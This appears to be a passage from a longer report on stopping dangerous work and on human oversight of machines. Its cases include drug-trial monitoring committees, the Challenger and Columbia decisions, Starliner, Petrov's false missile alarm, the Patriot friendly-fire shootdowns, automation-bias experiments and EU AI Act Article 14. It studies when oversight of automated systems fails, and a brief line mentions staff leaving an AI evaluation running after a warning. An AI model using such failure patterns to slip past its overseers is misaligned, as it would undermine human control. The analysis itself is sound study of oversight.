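*Arrhythmia monitoring and outcome after myocardial infarction (BIO|GUARD-MI)* describes a trial of implanted heart monitors in which the committee raised a concern before the formal rule required it. At the first check, patients with monitors had more reported medical problems than the others. The committee suspected biased reporting, since everyone knew which patients had monitors, and told the steering committee although the result didn't meet the trial's criterion for stopping if success was unlikely. The sponsor had independent experts investigate, and the trial ended early. A stopping rule based on the number of events would not have revealed that the two groups might be reporting them differently.

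A committee can also be right to continue a trial despite an impressive result. Keith Wheatley and David Clayton described such a case, a British leukaemia trial, in a 2003 paper. In 1998, patients assigned to five courses of chemotherapy seemed to be dying at about half the rate of those assigned to four. The committee doubted that one extra course could help so much and let the trial continue. The difference shrank each year, and by 2002 slightly more patients had died in the five-course group. If the committee had stopped the trial in 1998, later patients might have gone through an extra course of chemotherapy without benefit.

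### Why early stops exaggerate benefits

The leukaemia trial is an extreme example of a general problem. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*, the plan for a review of such trials, warns that stopping rules tend to end a trial at a "random high", when luck has made the treatment look better than it is.

In the hypothetical heart trial, for example, crossing the boundary at the third check required a difference of about 5 percentage points in the death rate. If the drug's true benefit were 2.5 points, the trial could stop at that check only if chance made the benefit look about twice as large as it was. Every such trial that stopped there would therefore exaggerate the benefit, even though the drug worked and the committee had followed the rule.

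Victor Montori and colleagues reviewed 143 trials that had stopped early for benefit. According to *The orthopaedic trauma literature*, half of them had stopped after 66 or fewer outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks, across both groups. The typical trial reported a 47% reduction in risk, and trials with fewer events reported larger benefits.

That could simply be because trials of very good treatments stop sooner. To check, Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 on the same questions that hadn't, in a study published in 2010. The relative risk in the stopped trials was on average 0.71 times that in the others. If the completed trials found that a treatment reduced the risk by 20%, the stopped ones would typically show a reduction of about 43%. This comparison probably overstates the exaggeration, because the trials that reached their planned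 end exclude some of those with the luckiest results. But it is still a good reason to distrust the size of a benefit from a trial that stopped after a few dozen events.

Stopping early also leaves less time to discover side effects. *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial* asks committees to consider both the patients currently on the placebo and future patients, who may need information about harms that appear late. If the disease kills quickly, a committee may still be right to stop and accept a less precise answer.

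### Why rules fixed in advance work here

Drug trials suit advance rules unusually well, partly because everyone can agree on whether a patient has died. For outcomes that need more interpretation, such as heart attacks, a separate group of experts can check each case without knowing which treatment the patient received. Clemmensen, Schrage and colleagues (2021) emphasise in *Importance of swift event adjudication of endpoints for adequate reporting* that these checks have to be quick. Otherwise, the monitoring committee will be working from out-of-date figures.

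The events are also common enough to count, unlike reactor meltdowns. CAST's committee had 78 deaths to compare within two years of the trial's start. The placebo group gives the committee an estimate of what would have happened without the drug. Capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks generally lack such an estimate.

Finally, outsiders can hold the sponsor to its plan. The FDA typically asks to see a trial's monitoring plan before anyone checks the results, so a sponsor that disliked the early figures would struggle to change the rules unnoticed.

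*Reporting bias in medical research* describes a 1980 trial in which the investigators' own interpretation prevailed. Nine of the 49 patients taking lorcainide, a drug in the same class as flecainide, died, compared with one on the placebo. The investigators put the difference down to chance. Work on lorcainide ended for commercial reasons, and doctors prescribed similar drugs for much of the 1980s. The investigators didn't publish the results until 1993, when they wrote that earlier publication "might have provided an early warning of trouble ahead".

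## Challenger and Columbia: formal reviews that did not stop the flight

The space shuttle had flown only 24 times before Challenger's last launch, so NASA had far fewer cases to learn from than a committee monitoring a drug trial. It relied on layers of review. Before each flight, the companies that built the shuttle's parts certified in writing that they were ready, and managers at three higher levels checked the work. Challenger passed every review and broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. Columbia broke apart on its way home on 1 February 2003. Each carried seven astronauts. Both times, engineers had worried about the part of the shuttle that later failed but did not persuade their managers.

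### The night before Challenger's launch

Two solid rocket boosters helped launch the shuttle. Morton Thiokol built them in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. Each booster came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. The Rogers Commission, President Reagan's official inquiry, reconstructed the events of the night before the launch in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

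On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site would fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit overnight, about −5°C. They raised their concerns with Marshall by phone at 5:45. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager there, thought the engineers were recommending a delay and wanted to warn Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle programme. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were only raising questions and decided not to tell Aldrich.

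At 8:45, 34 people at three sites joined a second call. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that cold rubber is harder and would seal the joint more slowly, like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. His best evidence came from the coldest launch yet, in January 1985, when the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Gas had got past the first ring in both boosters and left the grease between the rings "jet black". When somebody pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F, Boisjoly answered that there had been much less of it. Others asked him to put a number on the danger, and he said he couldn't. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get more data on how the rubber behaved.

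Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, asked Joe Kilminster, his counterpart at Thiokol, who said he couldn't recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, was "appalled" by the recommendation but said he wouldn't launch if Thiokol objected, so Thiokol's recommendation was in practice a veto.

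Mulloy argued that NASA had no temperature limit for the joints, had flown 24 times without one, and shouldn't invent one the night before a launch. He said a 53°F limit might keep the shuttle from flying until April. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, but the discussion lasted thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers and Boisjoly showed them photographs, but both gave up when nobody seemed to be listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat".

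Four managers made the final decision without polling the engineers. They reasoned that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second ring would hold if the first failed. Kilminster went back on the line and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy and Mulloy hadn't heard the engineers' objections in the private discussion because the line had been on mute.

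Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz. He said he wouldn't want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a launch outside the conditions the booster was qualified for. They told him it wasn't his concern.

At about 11:30, Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich, but only to discuss the weather at sea. High winds had driven off the ships meant to recover the boosters, and NASA's written launch criteria required managers to discuss that. No criterion covered the temperature of the joints, so Mulloy considered the matter settled at his own level. They told Aldrich that NASA might lose some parachutes but didn't mention that a contractor had spent the evening arguing about whether the boosters would work.

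No one told Jesse Moore, the official in charge of space flight, or Gene Thomas, the launch director, about Thiokol's concern either. Thomas testified that he wouldn't have launched below 53°F if he had known. The joints were at about 31°F when Challenger took off. Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard about the concern at about seven in the evening, before the second call, and learned at five in the morning that Thiokol now recommended launching. He told nobody, because he wasn't part of the chain that approved launches.

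### Proving that it wasn't safe

Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that a booster was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He realised only days later that the roles had switched, though Boisjoly had noticed it during the call.

The standard was impossible to meet. Challenger's boosters had six joints of this kind, and the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of them held. An engineer who predicted that all six would fail would have been wrong even about the flight that killed the crew.

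NASA treated another contractor similarly the next morning. Ice covered the launch tower, and Rockwell, which built the orbiter (the part of the shuttle that carried the crew), couldn't predict where the ice would go when the engines lit. A Rockwell vice-president said the company "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich took this as a small extra risk rather than an objection. The commission found that Rockwell had been ambiguous and that the ice didn't cause the accident, but it criticised NASA for seeming to require proof that the launch was unsafe.

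The simplest remedy would have been to treat anything short of a clear yes as a no. NASA's written reviews already worked roughly that way two weeks before a launch, when contractors had to certify that their parts were ready. But by the final evening the countdown was under way, and the launch would go ahead unless somebody stopped it. OpenAI's staff were in a similar position in June 2026, when they saw a warning and left an evaluation running.

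### Following the rules into an accident

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly agreed that the managers were under a lot of pressure. Mason and Hardy disputed this. Mason said NASA's remarks hadn't made much difference to him, and Hardy thought the discussion had been much like those before many other flights.

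The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. After years in the archives, she concluded that managers had largely followed the rules, although she had expected to find them breaking rules to keep to the schedule. She called what went wrong the normalisation of deviance.

Engineers came to accept O-ring damage gradually. The designers hadn't expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. When it did, on the second shuttle flight in 1981, engineers studied the damage, calculated that the ring had plenty of margin and accepted the risk. They then treated damage of that kind as normal. When worse damage appeared, they analysed it too and widened the range of what was acceptable. They based each step on calculations, and every shuttle flight before Challenger returned safely.

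By 1985 NASA's own procedures were helping to hide the O-ring problem. After an O-ring failed in a nozzle joint, NASA placed a formal constraint on future launches, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. He had the authority to do this and was not required to tell Aldrich or Moore. Marshall had also stopped classifying O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it no longer appeared in the anomaly reports that went to Aldrich. Unlike pilots who land from an unstable approach, the NASA managers were not breaking a written rule.

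Vaughan also explained how the burden of proof could have shifted without anyone intending it. Marshall's managers always attacked a contractor's data, whichever conclusion it supported. Thiokol usually wanted to fly and had to show that flying was safe, but when it argued against flying, the same questions forced it to show that flying was dangerous.

That seems more convincing than the idea that managers knowingly risked seven lives, but it doesn't excuse them. Not everyone had come to see the risk as normal. In a memo the previous summer, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, Boisjoly had warned of "losing a flight" unless Thiokol put a team to work on the joint. Thiokol's managers also didn't need a new rule to stop the launch. Hardy had already said he would accept their refusal, so they only had to repeat what they had told NASA an hour earlier.

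### What a better chart might have done

Some statisticians think the engineers had stronger evidence than they realised. The discussion on the call centred on launches where the O-rings had suffered damage, and those had taken place at anything from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The flights without damage make the pattern much clearer. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights:

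| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) ≈ 0.4%.

In 1989, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the same flights to estimate the risk of a catastrophic joint failure. They estimated at least 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. By those estimates, waiting for warmer weather was worthwhile if losing the shuttle and its crew was more than about nine times as bad as a delay.

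The 13% figure is much less certain than it sounds, because nobody had launched a shuttle within 20 degrees of that temperature. The statisticians were also working after the accident, so they knew which question to ask. When Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data, criticised the engineers' charts in 1997, Boisjoly and several co-authors replied that the engineers hadn't known the O-ring temperatures for all the earlier flights. The engineers had only a few hours to prepare, and some of their charts were handwritten.

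A good chart might still have changed Lund's mind. Anyone who wants to stop dangerous work should look at the cases where nothing went wrong as well as those where something did. But the engineers needed such strong statistics only because NASA wanted them to prove the danger. Their argument that nobody knew how the joint would behave at 31°F should have been enough to stop the launch.

### Columbia and the missing photographs

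On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its external fuel tank and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour. The foam was roughly two feet long and more than a foot wide, according to a NASA teaching case (2011). Cameras caught the strike but couldn't show whether it had damaged the wing. The foam had probably made a hole in the wing's front edge, and hot gas entered the wing when Columbia re-entered the atmosphere sixteen days later.

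Vaughan's account of the O-rings largely applies to the foam that struck Columbia. Foam wasn't supposed to come off the tank, but it had done so on most of the flights for which NASA had good pictures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had come to see foam strikes as a "turnaround" problem, meaning something to repair between flights. Foam from the same part of the tank had hit a booster three months before Columbia's launch. NASA kept flying, partly because it wanted to finish a section of the International Space Station on time.

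Columbia's engineers asked for the military to photograph the wing in orbit. In a passage that Spaceflight Now reproduced, the board counted three requests for images and at least eight other "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. The group that had analysed the launch film made the first request the day after launch. The other two came on 21 January, one in an email from Rodney Rocha, an engineer who was helping to lead the team assessing the damage.

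Two managers then approached the Defense Department informally. On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, found out and asked colleagues, but not the team assessing the damage, whether anyone had a formal requirement for the pictures. Nobody claimed the request, so she had it cancelled. Rocha wrote a furious email arguing that the decision was wrong, but never sent it because he didn't want to bypass his managers.

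His team now had to show that the images were essential, but it couldn't do that without knowing how bad the damage was, and it needed the images to find out. The board compared this with Challenger because in both cases engineers had to prove that something was unsafe.

Without photographs, the engineers estimated the damage using a computer model designed for much smaller debris. They told managers that the foam could have caused serious local damage but didn't threaten the flight. The mission management team unanimously accepted this assessment on 24 January. Transcripts reported by Spaceflight Now show few questions about the foam but long discussions of the temperature in a research module and of Columbia's landing weight.

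In Ham's defence, she believed that the crew couldn't have repaired serious damage, and she said later that she had tried to find out who wanted the pictures. But the board concluded that NASA might have been able to launch another shuttle, Atlantis, to rescue the crew if it had discovered the hole early enough. Managers also didn't always follow procedure. The mission management team was supposed to meet every day during a flight, but it met only five times.

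NASA also had safety staff whose job was to challenge decisions like these. They "frequently accepted critical risks" without supporting evidence, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003). Many relied on the shuttle programme for funding, which made it harder for them to oppose it.

### A separate chain of command

The board wanted NASA to create an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver, but not be responsible for cost or schedule. Headquarters would fund it directly. Under this arrangement, Mulloy couldn't have waived his own launch constraint, as he did six times.

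NASA eventually spread the role across three groups, for engineering, safety, and health. Their members work alongside a project but answer to a separate chain of command, and their funding doesn't depend on the project's manager. When a decision puts lives at risk, the technical authorities must agree that the risk is acceptable, and the people taking the risk must consent.

NASA also wrote a procedure for formal dissent. Someone who thinks a decision is seriously wrong can ask for a higher-level review. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, then their positions and reasons, and take them to the next level of management. If that doesn't settle the matter, it can go up to NASA's administrator. The dissenter can escalate the decision but has no authority to stop the work, because the project's manager may proceed at risk in the meantime after telling the next level up. That would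 be a serious weakness on the eve of a launch, although in 1986 even a message to Aldrich might have been enough.

In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, but this time the person making the decision knew who objected and why. The two didn't appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and the flight ended safely.

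After Columbia, crews inspected the heat shield on every flight, using cameras on a long boom. This less formal change may have mattered just as much, because an engineer who was worried about the wing no longer had to justify asking for a picture.

### Starliner comes home empty

Boeing's Starliner capsule gave NASA's reforms a difficult test in 2024. It took off on 5 June, carrying astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station for a planned stay of about a week. Five thrusters failed as it approached, and for a while it couldn't move forward or fully control its direction. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA then had to decide whether Starliner was safe enough to bring the astronauts home.

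In August, after weeks of tests and argument, NASA officials voted unanimously to bring Starliner back empty. Boeing disagreed. Starliner landed safely in September, but another thruster failed on the way down, this time in the crew capsule, leaving no backup for one direction of control. If the remaining thruster had failed too, anyone on board would have died, according to NASA's investigation, which The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes.

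The outcome was much better than in 1986, but the investigators found some of the same problems in their 66 interviews. Some people felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Managers who presented the data seemed to be lobbying for Starliner, and one interviewee compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill". Meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them in case one decided how the crew would return. The Independent's *Spacecraft that left astronauts stranded in space was one of Nasa's worst* quotes another interviewee, who said there was no "clear path for conflict resolution between the teams", though the dissent procedure was supposed to provide one.

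NASA's outside safety advisers, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, blamed part of the confusion on NASA's failure to formally declare a mishap or a close call soon after docking. A declaration would have put NASA's safety office in charge of the investigation. Instead, the panel found a long period when "risk ownership and the decision-making authority were unclear", according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. Many staff believed that their only task was to find a way to bring the crew home on Starliner. The panel thought NASA should have planned from the start to use another spacecraft unless somebody could show that the thrusters wouldn't fail again.

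The panel at first commended NASA's handling of the mission in its report on 2024 (Tribou, 2025, *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*). A year later it recommended that NASA change its rules to require a prompt declaration after any anomaly that affects the safety of a crew or spacecraft, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*.

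NASA could also bring the astronauts home on SpaceX's Crew Dragon, a backup it couldn't count on having in every case. NASA lost money and time and suffered some embarrassment by refusing to use Starliner, but it didn't strand anyone for good. The astronauts returned in March 2025.

Launching the astronauts on Starliner at all was probably the more serious mistake. Thrusters had failed on both of its earlier flights without a crew, and NASA accepted the risk without settling whether the thrusters were overheating. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, said investigators had often stopped before finding the real cause and accepted a fix or an "unexplained anomaly". This closely resembles how NASA had once treated damaged O-rings and falling foam. NASA (2026) also conceded that its desire to have two companies capable of carrying astronauts had influenced engineering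 decisions.

Isaacman had reasons to be hard on the programme. He was criticising his predecessors, and he had flown twice on Crew Dragon, as SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) points out. But the investigators finished their report before he took office, and their account of the meetings came from people who attended them.

Isaacman said in February 2026 that no crew would fly on Starliner until NASA and Boeing had understood and corrected the technical causes and the propulsion system was fully qualified. NASA had hoped to launch a capsule without a crew in April, but in June the flight still had no date and might have been a year away, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026). The lack of a date may be a good sign, because engineers rarely have time to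 find out why a thruster failed when the launch keeps being a few months away. In the five years before the crewed flight, Starliner had spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch, because the date kept slipping a little at a time.

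## People checking machines: missile warnings, algorithms and AI agents

Columbia's engineers needed a photograph that nobody would take, but people who supervise automated systems usually already have the machine's answer. They have to decide whether to believe it, sometimes in less than a minute.

### Five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off in a bunker south of Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge. A Soviet satellite had apparently detected a missile rising from a base in the United States, and the system then reported four more.

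Ground radar could give Soviet leaders perhaps 15 minutes' warning of an attack. The satellites, which had joined the warning system only that year, might double that. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain that Petrov's centre had to check the satellites' warnings and forward any it confirmed to the main early-warning command centre. Petrov decided that this warning was false. He believed that the United States would start a nuclear war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, according to Physics Today, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing. But missiles would have taken some minutes to come into the radar's view, so the lack of a radar signal was weak evidence at first.

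He was right. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors, because the sun, the base and the satellite had lined up. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began watching the same bases from a second angle, so that glare couldn't affect both satellites at once.

Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, and in an account held by the National Security Archive he decided not to notify his superiors. Pavel Podvig, one of Forden's co-authors, later wrote on his website, Russian Nuclear Forces (2022), that Petrov called the command centre above his and insisted that the alarm was false. The date is also slightly uncertain, since one semi-official Russian history puts the episode in July, though Podvig suspects an error.

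The larger dispute is whether Petrov prevented a war, which Podvig doubts. The computer automatically sent its alarm up the chain of command, where at least three more levels would have assessed it. Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the mistake. If none had, the General Staff could at most have issued a preliminary command readying the forces to retaliate. The Soviet Union planned to launch its missiles only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory, whereas the United States was prepared to launch on a warning.

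On this account, Petrov had no stop authority because there was nothing for him to stop. He reported the alarm to his superiors along with his opinion of it. Podvig still thinks he deserves praise. The system's designers were proud that computers made the assessment instead of people, so it took courage to contradict the computer, and Petrov couldn't know what his superiors would do.

Petrov's case is weaker evidence for human judgment than its fame suggests. No real attack came during the Cold War, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have been right every time. One correct call therefore can't show that an officer judged carefully. Petrov's reasoning could also have led him to dismiss a real attack, since a strike meant to kill the Soviet leadership before it could respond might have started with a handful of missiles.

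We also mostly hear about the judgments that turned out right. Podvig writes that false alarms happened all the time. If 30 out of 100 officers had confirmed a false alarm as real, and the levels above them had caught every mistake, hardly anyone would know their names. The case proves that a person can catch an error that a machine has missed, but we can't infer from it how often that happens.

### Two friendly aircraft

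Twenty years later, American crews operating the Patriot, a system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, made the opposite mistake. They had more authority than Petrov and much less time. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In Baum and Laux's terms, switching to automatic mode moves the operator from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

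Hawley, a US Army psychologist, had worked with the Patriot since the 1970s. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot worked at lower altitudes, in more crowded airspace, and Hawley's early research suggested that it shouldn't use the automatic mode against aircraft. But short-range missiles arrive too fast for a person to control each step of the response. After the Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect.

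On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their equipment sent the aircraft an identification request and received no reply. The crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

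The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributory factors. The Tornado's identification equipment probably had a power failure that its crew couldn't see. The Patriot's computer defined anti-radiation missiles very broadly, based on weapons from around the world when it should have used Iraq's. The Patriot crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The Army had also trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

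The crew shot down the Tornado by mistake, but the rules of engagement allowed it to fire. American investigators found that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any further launch. They kept the Patriots in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready again. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing several batteries told them to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley believes the officer only wanted to be prepared, and had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept,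 and the Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F-18 instead, killing the pilot.

The new safeguard gave a person the final decision, but he didn't know he was making it. The order "bring your launchers to ready" should have been a harmless precaution, but in automatic mode it had the effect of an order to fire.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, pointed out that the Patriot's settings were badly suited to this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while Iraq fired nine missiles at areas the Patriots were defending. If the software mistook only one flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would raise about ten false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and more than half of its warnings would be wrong. An operator who knew that would want other evidence before firing. But the operators had learned to trust the software, which would make sense in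 a heavy missile attack, when almost everything on the screen is hostile.

The board recommended giving operators more control, though it judged the missile defence a substantial success. The Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles, and none caused damage. Holding fire can also kill people if the missile is real. After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile, but Iraq fired no more of them.

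Petrov had reasons for doubt that didn't come from the satellite, and he knew the satellite system was new. The Patriot crews had neither advantage. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that people are very bad at this kind of supervision, and that a supervised system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley still saw similar mistakes in tests that departed from the script.

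### What experiments show about automation bias

Accidents can't show how common automation bias is, because investigators only look at cases that went wrong. To measure it, experimenters can plant errors and count how many people notice.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Half had only gauges. The others also had a computer aid that was usually right, and the researchers told them that the gauges were more reliable. When the aid failed to mention a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only gauges. When the aid made a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

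In a simulator study that Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, professional pilots did the same. An automated message reported an engine fire that the other instruments didn't confirm, and the pilots shut the engine down. Several later remembered seeing supporting signs that had never appeared. Telling some pilots beforehand that they would have to account for their decisions made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for checking the automation made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway.

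Expertise helps people catch a machine's mistakes, but not enough. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
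| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong, even though they could see the image themselves and so had much more information than a Patriot crew.

These experiments probably exaggerate the problem. The students had nothing at stake, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases. In a 2012 review of research on automation bias, Kate Goddard and colleagues pooled a handful of studies of medical decision aids and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. That effect is much smaller, but it is still worrying for a check that is supposed to catch the machine's errors.

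People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. In the comparisons Kahneman and Klein discussed, simple formulas usually did at least as well as experts, so an expert who often overrules a good formula will tend to make the results worse. A useful supervisor has to know when the machine is wrong, and a general tendency to trust or distrust it can't replace that knowledge.

### Green's case against requiring human oversight

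Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Ben Green's 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examines 41 such policies from around the world and criticizes this approach. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human involvement.

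According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't do what these policies expect of them. They defer to bad advice, overrule good advice, and don't reliably correct an algorithm's bias, so a policy that relies on them provides little protection. Green also argues that such a policy makes the algorithm look safe, so a government can adopt a tool that would otherwise be unacceptable. If the tool then harms somebody, the government and the company that sold it can blame the official who was supposed to be checking it.

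One of Green's examples is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced with the help of a score predicting whether he would reoffend. The company that produced the score kept the formula secret. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using such scores, partly because they were free to disagree with them. It also required that judges receive written warnings about the tool's limits. Green objects that, even with a warning, a judge who can't see how the score works has no good way to tell when to disagree with it.

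He wants a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all. The agency could still rely on human oversight, but it would have to produce evidence that the oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could adopt the tool. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, as Thiokol's engineers thought was right.

The best reply to Green comes from a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a computer's risk score before deciding whether to investigate a call. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they could form their own view from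 the caller's account and the family's records.

Other researchers accept much of Green's evidence but draw a milder conclusion. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that oversight can be effective if the overseer has the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the situation, control over their own behaviour and the right intentions. The Patriot crews arguably lacked only the understanding, which was enough to make their oversight fail. Johann Laux suggested in 2023 that institutions should assume overseers will sometimes fail, and check on them too.

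That seems right, but Green's main practical point still holds. If oversight works only under certain conditions, somebody has to show that those conditions hold before relying on it. Most of the policies he studied didn't require this. A small city might find such a test expensive, and it could delay useful tools as well as harmful ones. It therefore makes most sense for decisions such as prison sentences, where a mistake does serious harm.

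### The person nearest the machine

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that a human operator may absorb the blame for an accident much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but blaming the operator protects the technology and its makers. The operator had little real control over what happened, but was the last person who could have intervened.

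Elish's examples include Three Mile Island, where operators faced misleading readings, and Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, so the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious errors, but Elish argues that automation had taken away the routine flying they needed for practice, then returned control to them at the worst moment.

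The Patriot cases fit her description well. An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready status, for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Petrov believed the Soviet investigators had looked for a scapegoat too, so that nobody would have to admit the satellites had gone into service with flaws.

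The idea can also lead people to excuse too much. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been watching a television show on her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. But the NTSB found that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that the company supervised its drivers poorly. Uber had also recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Vasquez could have done her job better, but Uber had designed a job that people predictably do badly.

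### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act takes the approach that Green criticises, but it answers some of his objections. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used to sort job applications, assess credit or mark exams. Their developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people doing this must be able to:

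- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is behaving abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last of these is there because stopping can be dangerous too. A stop button that froze a surgical robot halfway through a cut wouldn't be enough. Another article requires the organisation using the system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Perez surveys many legal duties to make machines stoppable, and Article 14 is one of them.

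An extra rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by scanning faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can make exceptions for police and border authorities. Either person can therefore block a wrongful arrest, but both may well make the same mistake if they are looking at the same blurred photograph.

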